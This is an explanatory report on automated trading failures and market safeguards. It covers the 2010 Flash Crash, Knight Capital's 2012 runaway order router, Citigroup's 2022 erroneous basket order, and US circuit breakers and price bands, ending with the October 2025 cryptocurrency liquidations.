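The day after the official report came out, CME Group objected to its emphasis on the fund company's sale. CME pointed out that the seller had accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest, and had made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. The sale was an ordinary hedge by an investor with a $75 billion portfolio, and no one else in the market knew how large it was.

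These facts count against the idea that the seller pushed the price down by itself, but they are compatible with feedback. In the example above, the seller aims for 9 per cent of volume but stays below 5 per cent throughout, because its program follows the previous minute's volume and volume grows too fast for it to keep up. Berman similarly replied that the sale had mattered because it changed how other participants behaved, which took several minutes. CME Group had an interest in the argument, since it ran the market where the fall began. But its figures show that counting each firm's sales cannot establish who caused the crash.

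High-frequency traders were the other main suspects. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, using records from more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that traded often but held little, then classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. For each second, they compared the change in each group's holdings with the change in price. This relationship changed during the crash for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders.

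High-frequency traders still did some harm. On ordinary days they tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell, and they did the same on 6 May. At first their buying softened the decline, but when they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, they competed with the fund company for the few buyers left. Their usual behaviour had different effects because the market had changed, so anyone who checked only whether the programs were working normally would have found nothing wrong.

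Kyle concluded that the high-frequency traders' holdings were too small either to have caused the crash or to have prevented it. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, against a sale of 75,000. The evidence is limited, because Kirilenko and colleagues studied only completed trades in one market and could not see orders that traders had placed and cancelled. They also did not claim that their statistics showed cause and effect.

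In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. On 6 May he had kept large offers to sell in the E-mini order book for about two hours, which probably added to the impression that sellers outnumbered buyers. But he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash, and he switched off his program just before the steepest part of the fall.

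Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen offered a different explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019). The E-mini and SPY, an exchange-traded fund, follow the same index, so their prices should move together. When the E-mini becomes cheaper relative to SPY, traders known as arbitrageurs buy it and sell SPY at almost the same moment. They profit from the gap, and their trades allow buyers in the share market to absorb some of the selling in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that this link broke down during the crash, leaving the futures market to absorb the selling alone.

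The E-mini records partly support this. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that other traders, probably arbitrageurs in many cases, bought most of the difference. If these traders stopped, no one else could take on so many contracts. But their absence would not explain why so much selling arrived at once, so the theory adds to the official account more than it replaces it. It also complicates the usual advice to loosen coupling. The link between the two markets spread the fall to shares, but it also brought in buyers, and cutting it may have made the fall in futures worse.

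### Firms that stopped to protect themselves

Many firms that usually bought shares stopped trading, either because their programs paused automatically or because their staff switched them off. SEC staff spent the summer interviewing these firms. The firms told Berman that prices had moved too fast and that they had reached their own limits on losses, holdings or risk. He had expected to hear about technical differences between exchanges. The firms also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Trading on wrong data would have been unsafe, and many did not want to trade in such a market even if the data were right.

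Withdrawing from the market was sensible for each firm. A program that keeps buying on false prices can bankrupt its owner, and an internal fault did ruin Knight Capital two years later. Unlike a reactor, a trading firm can reach a safe state just by cancelling its orders and waiting. But other people rely on those orders when they need to sell, so if every firm does this, the market has no buyers.

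Suppose 100 firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares. If only one firm has a rule to withdraw when the price falls 5 per cent within five minutes, it avoids a possible loss and the market loses 1 per cent of its buyers. If all 100 have the rule, the same fall removes offers for 100,000 shares at once, and the next seller may find only stub quotes. Different thresholds would not necessarily help, because each firm that withdraws may push the price down to the next firm's limit.

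In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) used this problem to revisit the argument between Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. They drew on 189 interviews with people in the industry and three visits to Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose trading strategies come from machine learning. They found that firms across the industry took care to test strategies on past data, increase their trading gradually, and have kill switches that immediately cancelled all their orders. Tyler Capital had gone further than most in adopting the habits of high-reliability organisations, such as reporting and studying small faults before they grew.

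Min and Borch recommended such habits, but argued that under some conditions these can make the whole market less stable. Both sides of the older argument had mostly studied organisations in isolation. A trading firm that suspends its trading may well make accidents more likely at other firms, because their programs react to the same order book, whereas an aircraft carrier that suspends its flights does not put other carriers at greater risk. Min and Borch therefore wanted regulators to address the connections between firms as well as each firm's conduct.

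Their evidence is stronger on how firms behave than on what happened in 2010. They visited one unusually careful firm years after the crash, and their account of the day relies mostly on official documents. They also gave some weight to delays in the New York Stock Exchange's data, which they said made traders doubt the prices they saw. Some firms Berman interviewed had noticed delays in the public data, but most of the firms that mattered took prices directly from the exchanges and did not consider the delays a serious problem. Either way, the firms withdrew because they were uncertain, and rapid price changes alone were enough to cause that uncertainty.

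Berman compared the afternoon to a stadium crowd, who can all see if everyone stands or everyone sits, but not if half stand and half sit. When a single firm stops trading, it removes its offers to buy, but other people's orders to sell remain. The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, which is why regulators soon turned to common halts for individual shares.

### Crashes shorter than a human reaction

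The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues argued that similar but much smaller events were common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), they searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for very short crashes and spikes. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 such events, or about 14 on an average trading day.

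Johnson and colleagues then found that the sizes of the longer events roughly followed a power law, in which an event twice as large is always rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds or spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds. They noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in danger, and concluded that at roughly this speed markets change from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone. In their model, the sudden moves occur when many programs have only a few strategies to choose from, so large groups of them buy or sell together.

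The count is more convincing than the explanation. Public price data do not show who traded, so a change in the pattern near human reaction time does not prove that people dropping out caused it. A run of ten falling prices can also come from a single order rather than several programs. Suppose buyers on one exchange have offered to buy 100 shares at each price from $20.00 down to $19.80, in two-cent steps. One order to sell 1,100 shares can fill all of these offers within milliseconds. The price falls ten times, by 1 per cent in total, which meets the definition of a crash.

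*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), by Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon, examined the four most volatile months of 2006 to 2011. It attributed most of the small crashes to intermarket sweep orders and blamed the rules that governed them. US exchanges normally had to send an order elsewhere if another exchange displayed a better price. A trader could avoid this delay with an intermarket sweep order, which told one exchange to execute at once because he was sending his own orders to the exchanges with better prices. But he had to respect only the best price on each of those exchanges and could ignore the offers behind it. A large order could therefore trade at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better offers remained on another.

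A later study by Tobias Braun and colleagues, *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018), supported the simpler explanation. In at least 60 per cent of the events they examined, a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change. Several orders mattered in the rest, so interaction between programs may explain some of those events.

Under both explanations, people have too little time to step in, but the remedies differ. Checking each order before it reaches the exchange could block one that would trade through ten price levels, but it would not prevent a crash caused by many small orders that are each acceptable on their own, as on 6 May.

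In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied the largest price changes over ten-second periods, using Nasdaq records from 2008 and 2009 that identified trades by high-frequency firms. Johnson's team lacked this information about traders. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency firms caused the price changes. On average, the firms traded against the price changes, buying while others sold. Ten seconds is much longer than the events Johnson's team studied, so the results do not directly contradict theirs, but they are evidence against the view that fast traders generally make sudden price moves worse.

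This result held only when a single share moved. When several shares made extreme moves at once, high-frequency firms on balance traded in the same direction as the price and added to the pressure. A firm can absorb a fall in one share if it is not losing money on the others, but on 6 May hundreds of shares fell together.

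## Knight Capital's forty-five minutes, 1 August 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American brokerage Knight Capital spent about 45 minutes trading shares that nobody had ordered. The program was simple automation, with no AI. Knight lost more than $460 million. Unlike the Flash Crash, in which sound programs failed together, this failure came from a single broken program, and the people responsible for it worked at one firm.

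The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled the regulator's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, ran on eight servers. It split each customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003.

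Power Peg used a counter to add up the shares traded for each parent order, and stopped sending child orders once the total reached the number the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was filled, but this did no harm as long as nothing switched it on.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. To switch on the new code, they reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. From 27 July Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

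When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. If a customer wanted 100 shares, a working server bought 100 and stopped, but this one kept buying 100 more. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

From 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

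### What the staff saw and did

The first warnings came an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01, an internal system responded to orders for early trading by sending 97 emails to a group of Knight staff. The emails mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who had read them and recognised Power Peg, a function abandoned nine years earlier, would have had time to check all eight servers before any harm began. Nobody used the emails to diagnose the fault after the market opened either.

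When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in Knight's 33 Account. The account held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order, but also positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. They were watching PMON, a risk screen that showed positions only after trades had taken place. It gave no automatic alerts and did not show the accounts' limits, which users had to know already. Heavy trading also delayed its reports and made them inaccurate.

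The New York Stock Exchange noticed the problem too and contacted Knight within minutes of the opening, according to the New York Times report *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012). Another press report, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), put the call at about 9:35 and described Knight's traders and supervisors struggling to find which of their systems was at fault.

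Knight had no procedures for such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology staff, who tried to find the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was reasonable, since the trouble had started on the new code's first day and undoing the latest change often fixes a software fault. But those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag. The SEC found that removing the code made the problem worse, because new customer orders set off Power Peg on those servers too. If the staff had disconnected the router first, removing the code would not have added to the losses.

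Accounts differ on how the trading ended. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending the orders. Unnamed sources in the report on Slashdot said the exchange had called several times and then decided to shut the firm off.

The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 148 or so stocks involved, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*, so Knight could undo very little of its trading. After the Flash Crash, regulators had set clearer rules on which trades exchanges could cancel. In *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012), published by the law firm CMS, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said these rules had given the market certainty. Other traders could therefore rely on keeping most of what they had bought from Knight, and Knight had to bear the loss. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount. Knight needed emergency funding to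 stay open, and merged with another company the following year.

### A limit that could have stopped it in about a second

The 33 Account already had a limit of $2 million. But Knight had not connected it to the system that sent orders, so exceeding it had no effect. The time an automatic limit would have needed follows from the size of the final positions:

*$3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion*

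*$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second*

*$2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second ≈ 0.8 seconds.*

This assumes that the positions grew steadily and all counted towards the account's limit. The growth was probably uneven. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that trading in all stocks on the exchange was 12 per cent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 per cent above it by the third. Trading peaked at 9:58, at about six times its usual level, then fell sharply. If Knight's positions had at first grown at a hundredth of their average rate, they would have taken about 80 seconds to reach the limit.

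A slow start would hardly have changed the loss, however, because the limit is set in dollars. Whether it tripped after one second or 80, Knight would have held about $2 million of unwanted positions, plus those from any orders already sent. Knight eventually lost about 7 cents per dollar of its final positions. At that rate, $2 million would have cost it $140,000.

At Knight's trading speed, a limit that counts only completed trades can trip too late. If the reports of those trades arrive five seconds late, the firm adds another $12 million to its positions before the limit trips. A limit works better if it counts each order when the firm sends it. The SEC criticised Knight because even its existing position limits did not count outstanding orders.

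A $2 million limit might have been too strict, because the 33 Account also held temporary positions from ordinary business and an automatic cut-off might have halted the router on a busy but normal day. At the average rate, a $20 million limit would have tripped after eight seconds and cost Knight about $1.4 million, a small fraction of the actual loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

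The SEC also suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. If customers have asked for 100 shares and the router has already bought 200, something is wrong. A program can make this comparison without any information about Power Peg, flags or missing files.

A person could not have acted as quickly as an automatic limit but could still have prevented most of the loss. If the losses accumulated at a steady rate, a manager who disconnected SMARS when the exchange called at 9:35, five minutes into the forty-five, would have limited them to about $50 million. People therefore met the timing condition for preventing a loss that threatened the firm, but not for keeping the loss trivial.

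### Checks before an order leaves the firm

US regulators had already considered this kind of accident. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, describes a hypothetical faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to detect the problem, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

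The rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. The checks must be designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set financial limit, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC staff's guidance, *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), requires the checks to be automatic if any electronic system helps to execute the trade. It allows people to make them only if the whole trade is manual, as when a broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person.

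Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight for about a year before the accident, and the firm believed it complied. Its compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. One control restricted prices to within 9.5 per cent of the market price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the day's first auction, as the 212 orders did.

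Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not check whether others could send mistaken orders for different reasons, and the SEC concluded that this response was too narrow. Knight paid a $12 million penalty. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, identified the case as the SEC's first enforcement of the rule.

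The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order at once, though the firm doesn't need a single button for this. Britain has kept RTS 6 in its own rules since leaving the EU.

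Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have saved Knight, because the trades already made would have stood and SMARS would have kept sending new orders. For this reason, RTS 6 also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without disrupting the market.

Another part of RTS 6 fits Knight's fault more closely. Firms must limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat, and once it reaches the limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff can then take as long as they need to find the cause while trading is off, whereas Knight's system kept trading until someone decided to stop it.

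RTS 6 also requires monitoring systems to alert staff within five seconds. At Knight's average rate, the firm would have taken on about $12 million of positions in that time. Alerts are more useful for problems that develop slowly or that no fixed limit covers.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London business made a mistake that automatic checks largely contained. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million in the field for the number of units, creating a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes what happened next.

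The trader checked the basket's value in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by their price. A data feed was unavailable that morning, so the system used minus 1 as the price. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, the figure the trader expected for a sale.

At 8:56 a single pop-up window showed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks and investment firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the other 646, which were soft, with one click and without scrolling through the list. A second window then showed a remaining value of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK". Approval prompts for AI agents can fail in the same way.

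| Stage | Stopped | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | 349 orders, $444 billion |
| Hard blocks at order entry | 58 orders, $248 billion | 291 orders, $196 billion |
| Orders rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 orders, $7 billion | 284 orders, $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during selling | 242 orders, $163 billion | 42 orders, $24.6 billion |

An algorithm split each remaining order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. Selling slowly loosened the coupling between the mistake and the market, and gave the trader time to notice. At 9:07 a risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares, when the trader expected the opposite. The trader checked the order, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then the algorithm had been running for almost 14 minutes and had sold $1.4 billion of shares,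 or about $1.7 million a second. A broad index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4 per cent. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The staff monitoring for such errors did not catch this one. The usual monitoring team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warnings appeared. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It noticed that the market was falling, and it called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why while its own firm was selling. A second team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, emailed a warning at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

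The FCA found that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a block since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, but Citigroup didn't add it in London until 11 days after the error. Even with this limit, a basket of $3 billion, about 50 times what the trader intended, would still pass.

Citigroup's other limits show how a control can remain in place but become ineffective. One of them suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the error. The FCA found that the original setting would have suspended more of the orders.

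### Stopping without a diagnosis

The Citigroup trader could act within a few minutes of noticing the problem because the trader's own order had caused it, and cancelling that order was the obvious remedy. Knight's staff were also present, had the authority to stop their system and knew early on that something was wrong. But their problem came from a missing file on one server and a change made seven years earlier. They could not find the cause in time, and they left the router connected while they looked.

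The SEC thought Knight needed to give its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Such guidance can be based on symptoms that staff can see but cannot explain. For example, a firm might tell its staff to disconnect the router if an account exceeds its limit and nobody can explain the excess within one minute. At Knight's average rate, positions would have reached about $150 million in that minute, and the loss would have been about $10 million. The same kind of instruction would suit an AI system, whose errors may be even harder to trace than a missing file.

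Disconnecting the router, SMARS, would have forced some customers to wait or use another broker, because it carried about 1 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. On most days the alarm might also have turned out to be false. But Knight could have reconnected SMARS after a false alarm, whereas it could not undo most of the trades.

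## Trading halts, price bands and slower auctions

A firm can disconnect its own router, but it cannot make other firms stop trading. US stock exchanges have had common rules for halting trading across the market since 1988, the year after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. The rules use circuit breakers, a simple form of automation that pauses trading for a fixed time when prices cross a preset threshold.

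### Halting the whole market

The broadest US circuit breaker depends on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. According to the SEC's guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent at any time stops it for the rest of the day. If the index closed at 5,000 on Monday, Tuesday's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

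*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by representatives of exchanges and trading firms, describes how a market-wide halt works. A computer receives a new index value every second. When the index crosses a threshold, the computer alerts the exchanges, and the exchange that lists each share orders trading in it to stop everywhere. During the halt, traders can generally enter and cancel orders but cannot trade. After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges hold auctions to set new opening prices. The halts triggered by falls of 7 and 13 per cent can each happen only once a day.

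Regulators have changed the thresholds three times. The first were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, which in 1988 meant 12 and 19 per cent. Share prices then rose so much that the same number of points became a far smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but on 27 October 1997 a fall of only 4.5 per cent stopped trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of the reopening, prices fell to the second threshold and the market closed for the day. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, so regulators decided that the breaker was too sensitive and replaced points with percentages.

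The new thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent were still in force during the Flash Crash on 6 May 2010. SEC chair Mary Schapiro told the Senate Banking Committee that the Dow reached its lowest point at 2:47 p.m., down 9.16 per cent and just short of the first threshold. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), an order that made the present rules permanent, notes that the 10 per cent halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. Only a 20 per cent fall would have stopped trading at that hour.

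Today's rules would probably have halted trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow was down 3.9 per cent at 2:42, and the S&P 500 fell about as fast. Had it fallen at a steady rate, the S&P 500 would have crossed the 7 per cent threshold at about 2:45, when the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. A halt from 2:45 to 3:00 would have prevented much of the collapse in individual shares, including many of the trades that exchanges later cancelled. It would also have stopped the rebound, in which the Dow recovered more than half of its loss by 3:00.

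### Price bands for single shares

A market-wide halt does not help when a single share collapses while the index is steady. Soon after the Flash Crash, regulators introduced a five-minute trading pause for any large company's share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. This pause began only after a trade had taken place at the bad price, whereas its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, blocks the trade.

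The committee that runs the LULD Plan explains the calculation on its website. A computer averages the prices of the share's trades over the previous five minutes to get a reference price. It checks the average again after 30 seconds, and updates the reference price if the average has moved by at least 1 per cent. For shares above $3, the band is 5 per cent either side of the reference price for large companies and 10 per cent for most others. For large companies, the band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

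Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $25 and a price band from $23.75 to $26.25. A big sell order uses up the offers to buy at $24.50 and $24.00, and sellers lower their price until the cheapest shares on offer cost $23.75. Another buyer offers $23.60, but no exchange may execute a trade below the band. A 15-second period called a limit state now begins. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. Otherwise the listing exchange pauses trading in the share everywhere for five minutes, which it may extend by another five, and then reopens trading.

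Like the five-second pause of 2010, the 15 seconds mainly help programs and traders who already have a plan, and anyone else needs the five minutes.

The band moves with the share price, so it limits how quickly the price can change but not how far. A share that loses 1 per cent a minute always stays a little above its lower limit, because the average price follows it down. It could lose about 45 per cent in an hour without triggering a trading pause.

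In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found that large, brief price reversals were rarer under the bands than before individual shares had any limits. The bands should have this effect, but comparing two periods cannot rule out that markets had become calmer for other reasons.

### 24 August 2015: halts that disturbed other prices

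The bands faced their first hard test on 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Chinese shares. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before shares opened in New York, the E-mini had fallen by 5 per cent, the most its exchange allowed at that hour. The S&P 500 never fell the 7 per cent needed to halt the whole market, but the bands paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times.

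Most of these pauses affected exchange-traded products, mainly funds. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 327 of these products accounted for 1,058 of the pauses, or about three each. The other 80 per cent had none.

Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning, nearly half of the shares that funds held did not start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange, which had its own safeguards against a disorderly opening. Suppose a fund holds 100 companies in equal amounts and 50 of them have not opened. If each of those may open anywhere between unchanged and 10 per cent down, together they could lower the fund's value by anything from nothing to 5 per cent. Arbitrageurs also cannot sell the 50 unopened shares to protect themselves, so they bid very low for the fund or do not bid at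 all.

*US Equity Market Structure*, a paper from the fund manager BlackRock (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), blamed late openings and halts for impairing fund pricing. It counted 773 pauses after prices had risen to the upper limit and 505 after falls, so the bands interrupted recoveries more often than declines. The ICI, the US fund industry's trade body, similarly argued that the rules had worked well at stopping trading but badly at restarting it.

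Fund companies had an incentive to blame the market's rules rather than their products. Late openings do not explain everything, since a large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung violently, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on schedule. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attributed the pauses in funds to a surge in trading just as the firms that usually buy and sell pulled back. Funds that closely followed the S&P 500 were especially likely to pause.

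Part of the problem was a rule about the first reference price of the day. If a share did not trade in the opening auction, the computer used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, which can be far apart in a nervous market. With a buyer at $10 and a seller at $30, the midpoint is $20. If the share's fair price was $25, even a band of 10 per cent, from $18 to $22, would have excluded it and forced a pause as the price rose towards it. The exchanges later replaced the midpoint with the previous closing price. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that the frequency of pauses then fell by more than 75 per cent.

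### March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

The present market-wide breaker stopped trading for the first time in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Time the index crossed 7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

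Staff at the New York Stock Exchange expected these halts and, on each of the four days, opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached the threshold. When it did, computers halted trading in more than 9,000 securities. All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

Futures trading stopped more slowly because CME Group did not receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff waited to hear about the halt on the call and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during the delays. The staff were alert, had the authority to act and only had to follow the rule, so a minute was close to the best that people could do. On 16 March, the shares had taken only one second to fall past the threshold.

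It is harder to say whether the halts calmed traders. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did, because prices became steadier afterwards. The SEC accepted that the mechanism had worked and that the halts had done no apparent harm, but it called the evidence on calming inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left almost no earlier trading for comparison. Share prices also usually swing most at the opening and settle later in the morning, with or without a halt. The SEC's caution seems right, particularly since the Working Group was judging its members' own rules.

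The market came close to another halt on 4 April 2025, after the United States announced broad new tariffs. The S&P 500 fell almost 6 per cent, its largest one-day fall since March 2020, but did not reach the first threshold.

### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker may cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Suppose an investor has to sell shares today to repay a loan. The index is down 6.5 per cent, and the market will close for the day if the fall reaches 7 per cent. If he waits, he may be unable to sell in time, so he sells now, which pushes the index closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues built a model in which a breaker makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold and more likely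 to reach it.

China provided the best-known example. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges began using a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7 per cent. The index fell 5 per cent that afternoon, and the fall reached 7 per cent about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days, and cited the magnet effect.

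Investors had other reasons to sell that week. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index also fell about 5 per cent on 11 January, when the breaker was no longer in force. But the fall of 2 percentage points in the six minutes after a pause meant to calm investors is hard to explain without some fear of the closure.

Research on single shares has found a similar but less dramatic effect. In *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), David Cho and colleagues studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share's price could not move more than 7 per cent in a day. They found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that prices fell faster near the lower one. Fear of being unable to sell therefore cannot fully explain the effect.

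The American evidence from 2020 mostly goes against a magnet effect. The MWCB Working Group pointed out that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching the 7 per cent threshold for a halt, and 12.18 per cent on 16 March without reaching the next threshold at 13 per cent. These two near misses are weak evidence, because a magnet effect that occurred only some of the time would also leave some near misses. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, tested the idea more directly with detailed trading records and found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, whereas a magnet effect would have made them rush to trade.

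These results are compatible if the effect depends on what a seller loses by being late. An American who missed the chance to sell at 7 per cent had to wait 15 minutes, and the threshold that would have closed the market for the day was still 13 percentage points away. In China that threshold was 2 points away. In October 1997 the two American thresholds were also close together, and the second closed the market. Many people later suspected that this had increased selling between the halts. A short pause with a distant second threshold gives people less reason to rush to sell.

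In 2016 an advisory subcommittee cited China's experience when it recommended raising the first US threshold to 10 per cent. One of its members later joined the Working Group and, after seeing the data from March 2020, agreed that the increase was unnecessary.

### A market without a common halt

Cryptocurrency trades around the clock on many separate exchanges, and no authority can halt trading on all of them. On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. US share trading had already closed for the weekend, but cryptocurrency was still trading.

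Many cryptocurrency traders use borrowed money. A trader with $10,000 can take a position worth $100,000, and a 10 per cent fall in the price then erases the whole $10,000. The exchange's program closes, or liquidates, the position shortly before that point so that the exchange doesn't lose money. Each forced sale pushes the price down towards the level at which the program liquidates the next trader, as stop orders can do in a share market.

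The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting over 1.6 million traders. More than $7 billion of this came within one hour, or about $2 million a second. The true total was probably higher, since Binance, the largest exchange, published at most one liquidation a second. Bitcoin had traded above $120,000 earlier in the day and fell below $105,000 on some exchanges.

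Binance said prices were lowest between 9:20 and 9:21 p.m. UTC, about half an hour after the announcement. A trader at his desk could have added money or reduced his position in that time, but it was 5:20 a.m. in Beijing.

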